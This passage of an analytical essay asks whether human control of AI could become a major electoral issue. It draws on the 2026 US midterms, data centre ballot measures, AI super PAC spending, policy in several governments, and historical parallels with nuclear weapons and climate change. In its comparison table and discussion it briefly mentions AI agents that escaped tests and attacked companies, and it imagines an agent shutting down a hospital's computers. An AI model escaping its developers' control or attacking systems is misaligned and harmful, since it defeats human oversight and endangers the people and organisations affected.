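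Ballot measures are easier to interpret, because they let people vote on a proposal without choosing a party. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures that limited data centres or related construction, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The count is slightly inflated, since the Kansas measure concerned a type of battery storage. Even so, the results show that people vote against data centres as well as opposing them in polls, and that this opposition extends to voters who did not support Democrats. The results don't show whether the same people would vote to stop the development of more intelligent machines, because none of the measures described proposed that.

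### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs also fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

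The contest between the two networks only superficially resembles the one between de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans, because both networks depend on money from people who build or finance advanced AI. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The networks disagree about who should regulate AI and how strictly. Neither is campaigning to keep humans dominant by banning advanced AI, so a committed Terran would have had no reason to donate to either.

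AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. By comparison, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against Brown in Ohio alone. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two AI networks, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. Figures for individual contests depend on how each writer counts. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts spending for Darline Graham in South Carolina at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan gives $4.8 million. Some later results in the table come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Guardrails Alliance, which appears in three rows, describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

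| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
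| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
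| California 34th District | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | Gomez lost |

Graham's defeat attracted the most attention, partly because her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". But Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, including Marques, who had the support of the network that wants stronger safeguards. These results mostly reflect a bad year for Republicans. Gomez's is the only general election defeat in the table that the swing to Democrats can't explain, and one seat is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

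White's headline figure is that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. The figure is also easy to misread, because more than 85% of the losing money was the crypto industry's spending in Ohio.

The AI networks' spending after June is better evidence of how they saw the public mood. Sledge reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and argues that they retreated because voters had turned against data centres and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future said instead that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known. Both reasons could be true, but Brockman also withdrew a planned donation of $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For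 ‘Leading The Future’*, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both men would have had less reason to do this if they had thought the public was on their side.

The spending still affects the policy agenda. A legislator who saw a committee spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to write a bill like the RAISE Act, and voters would never know about it. But the fight also made Bores much better known. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

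### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither American party clearly has issue ownership of AI, meaning that the public believes it handles the issue better than its rivals. In the early release of the AP Voter Poll, 43% of voters trusted neither party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a September poll by the New York Times and Siena had given Republicans a small advantage on AI, the only issue in the poll with an encouraging result for them.

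Two months later, the campaign group Climate Power published an exit poll by Hart Research in which Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centres among voters in battleground contests, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power opposes the Republican position and had an interest in the result, and battleground voters differ from the whole electorate. But the two polls do not necessarily conflict, because a voter can trust Democrats to keep a data centre away from her house and trust Republicans to stay ahead of China in AI.

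The parties were also divided internally. Early in 2026 GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that Democrats had yet to agree on a strategy, while Republicans had to balance loyalty to Trump against their voters' worries about prices. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" that intensified other economic worries. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had criticised the unchecked spread of data centres. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, have made a joint appearance over AI.

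That alliance suggests the issue cuts across the existing party division, as Carmines and Stimson's theory requires, but the theory also requires party leaders to take opposite sides and keep to them. Democratic leaders took a side on data centres during 2026, and some Republicans then moved towards their position. Neither party's leaders have offered voters a position to choose or reject on whether humans should build machines more powerful than themselves.

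### What congressional staff expected

In April 2026 Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% chose "Artificial intelligence/data centers", including 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff. By comparison, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 37% chose health care.

Seven months later, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or major. Comparing this with the staff's 6% exaggerates how out of touch the staff were, if they were at all. Each member of staff had only three choices, while voters could give every issue a high rating. The 6% is also the share of staff who thought the issue would be near the top, not an estimate of how many voters would rate it highly. If every member of staff had expected AI to come fourth, the result would have been 0%.

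The staff probably did not foresee how quickly local opposition to data centres would grow. PBS News reports that opposition in polling by the Annenberg centre rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer. Some of the staff may have counted the subject under energy, which 14% listed. The survey is still a useful record of the policy agenda in the spring before the election, when most of the people who advise members of Congress did not think that AI would decide many votes and had little electoral reason to give it higher priority.

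### The White House, China and the United Nations

After the summer's incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown, officials gave AI a great deal of attention within a few weeks. Trump at first dismissed the alarm. By 14 September he had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. This was consistent with the orders he had signed in 2025 to limit state regulation and speed up permits for data centres.

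On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with the risks. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

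Four days before the accord, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. According to Reuters, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei had briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. This is perhaps the closest thing so far to the world conference that de Garis wanted.

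The word "superintelligence" in these titles is weaker evidence than it appears. Trump has renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal documents, according to the Associated Press story in Boston 25 News, so his government may use the phrase even for an ordinary chatbot. The content of the agreements is a better guide. A channel for reporting incidents would be equally useful if an AI system escaped its developers or if criminals used one to attack a bank. External audits could look for signs that a system resists correction, or only for weak passwords.

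These steps show that loss of control had reached the policy agenda by the autumn of 2026, at least as one danger among several, but they do not decide whether to build more powerful machines. The American government chose the measures that burdened the companies least, and all of them are compatible with building superintelligence as fast as possible. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which quick promises are made before anyone has asked the public to give something up.

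### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has a much more extensive law on AI, but it has recently given companies more time to comply. Its Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which start in December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU thus delayed more general precautions while adding rules against harms with identifiable victims. The European Commission proposed the original AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when probably few voters were demanding it.

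In the United Kingdom, the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced systems. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee includes members from several parties, so this was a disagreement between some legislators and the government more than one between parties, and it would have done little to help voters who wanted stricter control of AI decide whom to vote for.

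China regulates AI without competitive elections. Its rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable some of their custom agents before then, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. The government adopted these rules, which affect how people relate to machines, without having to win a public debate. De Garis's prediction of a world divided into parties does not fit such a system well. Human control of AI could become a leading concern of the state there and still fail the second and third tests, because opposition parties cannot take the other side and voters cannot act on the issue.

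| Political system | Recent action, 2026 | Who disagreed in public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary accord, dialogue with China | Parties over data centres, and rival industry-funded networks over regulation |
| European Union | Delay of high-risk duties, new bans on abusive images | No clear division between parties over human control |
| United Kingdom | No bill on the most advanced systems | A parliamentary committee and the government |
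| China | Rules on humanlike AI services | No legal opposition party |

The table compares recent events, not the whole of each system's politics. Still, only the United States has had anything like an election about AI, and it was about where to build data centres and who pays for their electricity. This may be partly because the country has unusually many data centres and many of its local governments can put a question directly to voters. Another possible reason is that American campaigns are expensive and AI companies have a lot of money to spend, which gives their critics a visible opponent.

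### Did officials move before voters?

On data centres, the public seems to have moved first, as de Garis expected. Residents were protesting, and Georgians had voted out two utility commissioners, before most national politicians took up the cause. Nazzaro and Frazin date the Democrats' agreement on the issue to about a year before the midterms, around the time of those victories in 2025. Abbott and other Republicans changed position later, as opposition grew.

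Politicians probably also sped up the growth in opposition to data centres. Opposition rose by 12 points between the Annenberg poll early in 2026 and the summer, when Democrats were already campaigning on the issue. Those campaigns may have led some voters to oppose data centres. If so, politicians and voters were following each other, and who moved first will matter less than it does in Carmines and Stimson's theory.

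Governments acted on loss of control, by contrast, with little public pressure. New York legislators wrote the RAISE Act, the Security Council held its briefing and Trump signed the accord while hardly any Americans were naming AI as the country's main problem. The share of voters who said AI could get out of control had barely changed in a year, so officials were not responding to a sudden rise in fear. The pressure came from a small number of people, including AI developers, and from incidents the developers had disclosed. This fits Kingdon's account, in which governments can act without much public attention.

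In the best-known contests, Republican candidates spent the autumn explaining their position on data centres instead of campaigning on the accord, which suggests that the White House had not expected it to win votes. Officials may still have been anticipating voters, since most Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control and the president, with a difficult election five weeks away, had a reason to be seen acting.

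## Comparison with nuclear weapons and climate change

Nuclear weapons and climate change are the two other modern issues people have most often described as threats to civilisation. Pollsters have asked Americans about both for decades, so we can see how public concern changed after the first alarm, which is not yet possible for AI.

### From Hiroshima to the test ban

Some of the first people to campaign about nuclear weapons were physicists who had supported using them. In 1946 they helped form the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which aimed to "arouse the American people" to the danger, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

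Fallout made the fear much more personal in the 1950s. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how American bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 radioactive strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, ran an advertisement showing the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a little girl. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. In Britain, the marches from the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew up to 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

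Boyer reports that 64% of Americans in 1959 listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the issue soon disappeared from the list. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63% named Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war, even though people could give two or three answers. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons surged in 1954 and fell steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions used to attract hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded.

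The fall from 64% to 16% may be exaggerated. Boyer cites two publications for the figures (a study of Americans' hopes and fears and a collection of Gallup polls), so the questions may have differed. Some people who feared war in general may also have answered "Vietnam" in 1965. But even a much smaller starting figure would have been far above the 10% in the first of the three tests.

The issue met the second criterion less well, because the parties did not settle into opposite camps. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, raised nuclear testing in his 1956 campaign and lost. In September 1963 the Senate approved, by an overwhelming majority, a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

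### Why the fear faded

The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and both superpowers kept building missiles. Boyer therefore asked why people had stopped paying attention.

He considered two popular explanations inadequate. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people numb themselves to a danger too terrible to contemplate, and others blamed the influence of the armed forces and weapons manufacturers. Boyer accepted that both mattered, but they were present in 1959 as well as in 1969, so they can't explain the change. He proposed five other reasons:

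1. The risk seemed smaller. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union really had improved.
2. The danger became less immediate. Tests moved underground, memories of Hiroshima dimmed, and television had little to show.
3. Officials promoted the "peaceful atom", which promised cheap electricity and medical wonders. By 1973 the country had 37 nuclear power plants.
4. Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence suggested that the weapons would prevent their own use.
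5. The Vietnam War took over the news and the time of activists, and the young radicals of the New Left thought SANE was stodgy and elitist.

Boyer couldn't measure how much each reason contributed. The Vietnam War probably deepened the decline but can't have started it, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965. The first two reasons fit the dates better. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* also supports the first reason. In it, Mueller analysed some 200 poll questions asked since 1944 and found that Americans' expectations of a world war varied with the level of Cold War activity.

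The treaty also removed the part of the problem that affected people at home. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, said it might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Once parents worried about strontium in milk had got what they wanted, people worried about nuclear war lost their most numerous allies.

Electricity bills and data centres could play the same role for AI. A campaign that recruits people through local grievances can lose them once those grievances are resolved. If governments made AI companies pay for their own power and build away from houses, many people who now oppose data centres would have no further complaint, and the companies could go on building more capable systems.

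Official agreements might have a similar effect. Like the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s, the White House accord and the talks with China address the danger without stopping the technology's development. They have not yet reassured Americans much, since fear of losing control was about as common in the week after the accord as a year earlier. A formal treaty might be more convincing than a voluntary accord.

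### The freeze campaign

Fear of nuclear war returned in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine attributes the revival of the antinuclear movement to contamination from nuclear power plants, the renewal of the Cold War, and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed activists for other causes. Three-quarters of Americans polled in late 1981 expected a nuclear war within a few years (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*).

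Campaigners proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported this freeze, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. That June, hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York City.

In September 1982, Wisconsin became the first state to approve a freeze ballot measure, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. In November the freeze passed in eight more states, the District of Columbia and 29 cities and counties, by an average of about 60% to 40%. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, called the November vote the largest referendum in American history. Support was 66% in New Jersey, 59% in Rhode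 Island and only 52% in California, while Arizona rejected the measure.

Voters gave up little by supporting the freeze measures, which were advisory and could not stop missile production. New Jersey's even proposed spending the money saved on tax cuts and human services, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. Some of the 2026 measures against data centres restricted construction, so they are better evidence that voters will make sacrifices. But unlike the data centre measures, the freeze measures were about the danger of the technology.

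The freeze had less effect on who governed. CBS found that 55% of new House members favoured it, compared with 49% of incumbents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. About 80 of the 435 members were new, so if the members they replaced had favoured the freeze at the same rate as the other incumbents, the election raised support in the House by about one percentage point. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. In 1984 Walter Mondale, a Democrat who supported the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

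Many voters probably agreed with Mondale about the freeze but preferred Reagan on the economy, so Mondale's defeat does not mean that they had changed their minds about the freeze. The parties had taken opposite positions on it, as the second test requires, but it did not come close to deciding the presidency. A proposal to pause AI could also fail to decide an election, since it too is easy to support in a poll and voters would weigh it against everything else a candidate stands for.

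### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Both sides of the nuclear freeze debate expected it to change public opinion, and freeze groups organised viewing parties.

Overpeck concludes that the film had little impact on opinion about the freeze, though it led many Americans to get involved in the debate. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, similarly finds that the public thought nuclear war no more imminent after the film and that autumn's publicity about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun.

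Opinion had little room to move. Support for a freeze was already very high, and a Gallup poll around the time of the broadcast found that 40% of Americans thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*. A film or a real incident might therefore do more to make people think about a danger than to change their view of it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) had the best design for detecting this. In *Fallout From The Day After*, they surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how salient nuclear war was and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They disputed the impression that published opinion polls had given of the film's effect.

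The film may have mattered most to Reagan, who saw it about a month early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a sharp reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. But in the same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, Reagan also wrote that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent". In the same few months, the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of an attack, and either event could have alarmed Reagan without the film.

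The public's interest did not last. *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (FrameWorks Institute, 2016) reported that nuclear weapons ranked "exceptionally low" among Americans' concerns, even though the institute's researchers thought the danger was growing. Attention to nuclear weapons has come in waves, much like the occasional bursts in Downs's last stage, except that the burst of the early 1980s produced one of the biggest protests in American history.

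### Climate change as a permanent low priority

Climate change has never received the attention in the United States that nuclear weapons did in 1959. In October 2026, 1% of respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change in response to Gallup's open-ended question about the country's most important problem, the same share as in every month from April to September. The technology category, which includes AI, was also at 1% in October.

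Concern is far more common than that. The share of Americans who worry "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Jones, 2026) puts the share at 44%, just below the record of 46% in 2020.

News coverage rose and fell in a similar way in the first of these periods. According to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), the sociologist Robert Brulle said in 2012 that coverage had peaked in 2007 and 2008 and then fallen to about its 2002 level.

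A second measure, the share of Americans who call climate change a very big problem, has hardly moved in a decade. It was about 40% in 2016 and 39% in 2026, according to figures from CNN's Harry Enten cited in The Western Journal's *CNN Data Analyst Admits People Simply 'Don't Care' About Left-Wing Climate Alarmism* (2026), an article on a conservative site. Only 3% made climate change their top issue for the midterms, which tied it for 14th place. The issue therefore has low salience, but the level of concern doesn't support the article's claim that voters don't care.

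If AI follows the same path, twenty years of polls could show widespread fear of losing control of it without the issue ever approaching 10% on Gallup's question.

### What moved concern about the climate

Researchers have studied the causes of concern about climate change much more thoroughly than the causes of concern about AI. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of how threatened Americans felt. They tested whether the index moved with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning, or statements by political leaders ("elite cues"), accounting for the economy.

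Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also had an effect, but the amount of coverage depended largely on those two factors. Extreme weather had no effect on the national index, and publishing scientific information had very little.

*Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins's (2012) summary of their own work, links these results to particular events. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, released in May 2006, raised concern strongly for about a year. Republican politicians began to question the seriousness of the problem in 2007, and concern fell. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the financial collapse of 2008 lowered it further. Concern rose again briefly in 2009 while House Democrats were pushing a climate bill, then dropped when conservatives campaigned against the bill in the Senate.

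Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, which is few for separating causes that often moved together, such as the recession and the Republican campaign. Politicians may also have been responding to a change in their voters that surveys had not yet detected. And a flood could alarm the people it affected without changing the national average. The study is still the best available evidence on what changes public concern about a slow, global danger, and it gives campaigners little reason to think that more information would be enough to raise it.

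The main lesson of climate change for AI is that party leaders can divide the public without changing the average level of concern. Suppose 60% of both Democrats and Republicans fear losing control of AI. If Democratic leaders then began to warn about it and Republican leaders began to mock it, the share might rise to 80% among Democrats and fall to 40% among Republicans. In a country with equal numbers of each, the average would stay at 60%, and people who saw only that figure would miss a major political change.

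### Party division at 1%

The parties quickly moved far apart on climate change. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. A bill to do this passed the House in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included very large subsidies for clean energy, with no Republican votes in 2022, and Republicans repealed or cut short many of those subsidies with no Democratic votes in 2025.

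The public's priorities barely reflected any of this. Three months after the House vote, Yeager and colleagues found that 1% of Americans named global warming or the environment in answer to the standard question. The share was the same in October 2026. Between those dates, Congress passed a major climate law and then partly undid it.

An issue can therefore divide the parties while ranking far from the top of voters' concerns, so species dominance could divide them before it becomes a top priority for voters. Party leaders moved first on climate change, which fits Carmines and Stimson's account better than de Garis's.

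But party division hurt the people who wanted action, because policies that only one party supports last until the other party wins. The test ban, which both parties supported, has lasted since 1963, though it required much less of voters and industry than cutting emissions would.

### The German Greens

Germany shows how much a small party can advance an issue. In the 1970s the state government of Baden-Württemberg, in the south-west, planned a nuclear power station near the village of Wyhl. Local winegrowers objected, students joined them, and in 1975 they occupied the site. The plant never opened. Campaigns like this one, along with opposition to pollution and new nuclear missiles, led to the founding of the Green Party in 1980.

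The Greens won seats in the national parliament in 1983 with 5.6% of the vote. Germany gives seats in proportion to votes to any party that gets at least 5%, so a small group of committed voters was enough. But other issues could still draw attention away from theirs. In 1990, when the country was absorbed in reunification, the West German Greens campaigned on the slogan that everyone else was talking about Germany while they were talking about the weather. They fell just short of 5% and lost all their seats.

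Eight years later, the Greens won 6.7% of the vote and joined a government led by the Social Democrats, who needed their seats for a majority. That government passed a law to support renewable energy in 2000 and another to phase out nuclear power in 2002. German voters' main worry in those years was unemployment, not the environment. Angela Merkel's government later extended the life of the reactors, but after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan it decided to close them. The last three shut down in April 2023.

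Climate change eventually topped some German polls of the most important issues in 2019, when school strikes brought huge crowds onto the streets. But by then the Greens had changed German energy policy and the positions of the larger parties.

Wyhl gives more reason for optimism about data centre protests than the history of fallout does. It began as a dispute over a building site, and some of the people involved went on to build a national party with much wider aims. But the protesters feared the nuclear power station itself, whereas a resident who objects to a data centre's noise may have no opinion on the AI systems being trained inside. The electoral system also matters, because a party with 6.7% of the vote spread evenly across the United States would win no seats in Congress. Americans who care mainly about AI therefore have to work through the two large parties or through ballot measures.

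### Where the comparisons hold

The size of the stakes is the least useful similarity between AI and nuclear weapons for predicting politics, though comparisons usually start there. Public attention to nuclear war had almost vanished by 1969, even though the stakes were at least as high as in 1959. The table lists five features that might matter more.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Loss of control to AI |
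|---|---|---|---|
| Visible precedent of harm | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and fallout | Heatwaves, floods and fires that warming makes worse | AI agents that escaped tests and attacked companies, with no mass casualties |
| Foreign adversary | Soviet Union | None, though countries resent each other's emissions | China, as a competitor |
| Main developers or producers | Governments | Companies and billions of consumers | Private companies |
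| Daily benefits to users | None from the weapons | Heating, transport, cheap goods | Chatbots, software, research |
| Speed | A war could take hours, but the threat has lasted 80 years | Decades | Unknown, with large changes in months |

A visible disaster does not necessarily create lasting public concern. People in 1969 knew what had happened to Hiroshima but paid little attention to nuclear weapons, and Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on concern about climate change. Fallout had more effect, probably because it was continuous, reached children and had an obvious source. Strontium-90 in milk clearly came from bombs, whereas people can attribute a flood to ordinary bad weather. An AI disaster would have to be as easy to attribute as fallout to have a similar effect. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, some people would blame the agent, while others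 would blame the company, the hospital's security or foreign hackers. The comparison supports predicting a burst of attention after an AI accident, but not lasting attention.

The role of a foreign adversary is a closer parallel, and a politically important one. Americans supported a nuclear freeze by large majorities but doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it, so the campaign asked for a mutual one. Most Americans today think the country has to compete with China on AI, so a proposal for the United States alone to stop would probably be unpopular too. The parallel is weaker on verification. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but it is much harder to see from outside what a company is training on its computers. A campaign for a mutual AI pause would have to persuade voters that the other side could not cheat, which the freeze campaign never fully did, even though nuclear weapons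 were easier to count.

AI is more like climate change than nuclear weapons in who builds the technology. The nuclear freeze campaign could address a single customer, the government, which could stop buying weapons. Private companies build the leading AI systems for profit and have already spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, which suggests that resistance to restrictions will be organised and well funded. Some of the people who run AI companies also publicly warn about their own products, which has no close parallel in either case. The atomic scientists of 1946 come nearest, but the government owned the bombs by then, while Amodei can still decide what his company trains.

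The benefits to users also make AI more like fossil fuels than bombs. The "peaceful atom" that Boyer describes may have distracted people from the weapons, but getting rid of a missile didn't require anyone to give up electricity. With AI, the system that helps a student with chemistry may be the same one that researchers fear losing control of, so a strict limit would take something away from the people who voted for it. Climate change suggests that concern will stay high and support for action in general will be wide, but that opponents will then campaign on the price of a particular bill. Of the similarities in the table, this one best supports a prediction because it depends on what voters would lose, not on how the danger looks.

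Both comparisons are weakest on speed. Boyer thought people got used to nuclear weapons partly because the danger was constant and nothing happened, and the same could be said of a climate that warms by a fraction of a degree per decade. AI may change too fast for people to get used to it, since each new system can do things the last one couldn't. That would support de Garis's expectation that visible progress would keep attention on the question. But the political changes described here were slow. The German Greens entered national government 18 years after their founding. In the United States, it took 14 years to go from an election in which both major presidential candidates supported capping emissions to a climate law passed without Republican votes. If AI systems that could escape human control are only a few years away, then at either pace, parties would not have enough time to form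 around the question.

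## The conflict over capital, and disputes over machinery and gene technology

De Garis wrote in 2008 that species dominance would be the equivalent of the question "Who should own capital?", which he thought had dominated global politics in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and led to the Cold War. This is a higher standard for a central political issue than nuclear weapons or climate change, because the conflict over capital created mass parties in every industrial country of Europe, and some of those parties still govern.

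### How ownership came to divide parties

Political scientists call a lasting division of this kind a cleavage. *Cleavage Formation* defines it as a durable conflict in which a social divide is reflected in hostile group identities and a struggle over policy. Disagreement alone does not make a cleavage. People disagree about whether to change the clocks twice a year, but hardly anyone chooses friends, a newspaper or a party on that basis.

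*Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967) traced Western Europe's parties to four conflicts: between central governments and outlying regions, state and church, landowners and industrialists, and owners and workers. The first three took different forms from country to country, but working-class parties appeared everywhere after early industrialisation. Wage-earners resented their working conditions and insecure contracts, and many felt their employers looked down on them. They formed unions and then socialist parties.

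Factory workers felt this grievance every day, shared it with the people at the next bench, and could name the man responsible. This matters because a miner could vote socialist without having read Marx, and most voters pay little attention to politics. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, note that cleavage theory starts from the premise that voters are inattentive, but that their work and education can still nudge them towards a party.

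Even so, the parties grew slowly. The table shows the German Social Democrats' results, taken from German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources.

| Election | Share of the vote | Seats (of 397, or 382 in 1871) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 3.2% | 2 |
| 1877 | 9.1% | 12 |
| 1881 | 6.1% | 12 |
| 1887 | 10.1% | 11 |
| 1890 | 19.7% | 35 |
| 1903 | 31.7% | 81 |
| 1912 | 34.8% | 110 |

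The party took 16 years to rise from 3% to 10% of the vote, and then almost doubled its share in the next three. From 1878 to 1890 a law banned socialist organisations and newspapers, though candidates could still stand for parliament. In 1907 the party won 29% of the vote but only 11% of the seats, because a candidate needed an absolute majority in the constituency, and the government and right-wing parties refused to redraw districts as people moved to the cities, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag (1871–1890)*. The Social Democrats did not enter the national government until October 1918.

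The widening of the franchise, which accounts of labour parties usually stress, was important in Britain, where roughly four in ten men could not vote before 1918. But German men had the vote from 1871, and German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)* shows that eligible voters stayed at 21 to 22% of the population from 1887 to 1912. Turnout, however, rose from about half in 1871 to 85% in 1912, so the Social Democrats could still recruit many people who had no habit of voting for another party.

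As in Germany, class politics developed slowly in other countries. *Lipset and Rokkan meet data* (Emanuele and Marino, 2025) studied 353 elections in 17 countries between 1870 and 1967. It scored each cleavage from 0 to 100, with higher scores when its parties won more votes and fewer voters crossed to the other side. Allowing for differences between countries, the class cleavage scored about 60 points lower in the 1870s than in the 1920s, 42 lower in the 1890s and 9 lower in the 1910s. It was stronger where industrial workers made up more of the workforce.

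### What the species dominance question lacks

No comparable group has a daily grievance about human dominance. Someone who loses a job to software has a grievance about the job, but a union could take up the case without having any view on superintelligence, and any settlement it won would probably provide severance pay or retraining.

Groups such as PauseAI are also weakly organised. Germany's socialist trade unions had about 2.5 million members by 1913, with strike funds and paid officials. Today's AI campaign groups have nothing on this scale, and their supporters do not share a workplace or depend on one another for their wages.

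Nearly all adults in democracies can already vote, so a new party can no longer gain much from an extension of the franchise. It has to win over people who support another party or have stopped voting. Established parties make it harder, but not impossible, for a new conflict to enter politics. Lipset and Rokkan thought that Europe's party systems had largely frozen by the 1920s, and observed that many parties of the 1960s were older than most of their voters. But Emanuele and Marino found that the class cleavage kept strengthening until the 1940s and that the other cleavages also changed, in different directions in different countries.

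The Cold War part of the comparison has a different problem, because capitalism and communism each had powerful states behind them. De Garis expected both the American and Chinese defence ministries to be Cosmist, so on his own account the Terrans would have no equivalent of the Soviet Union. His world war would have to begin inside countries, or after a major power had changed sides.

### Can humans be a political group?

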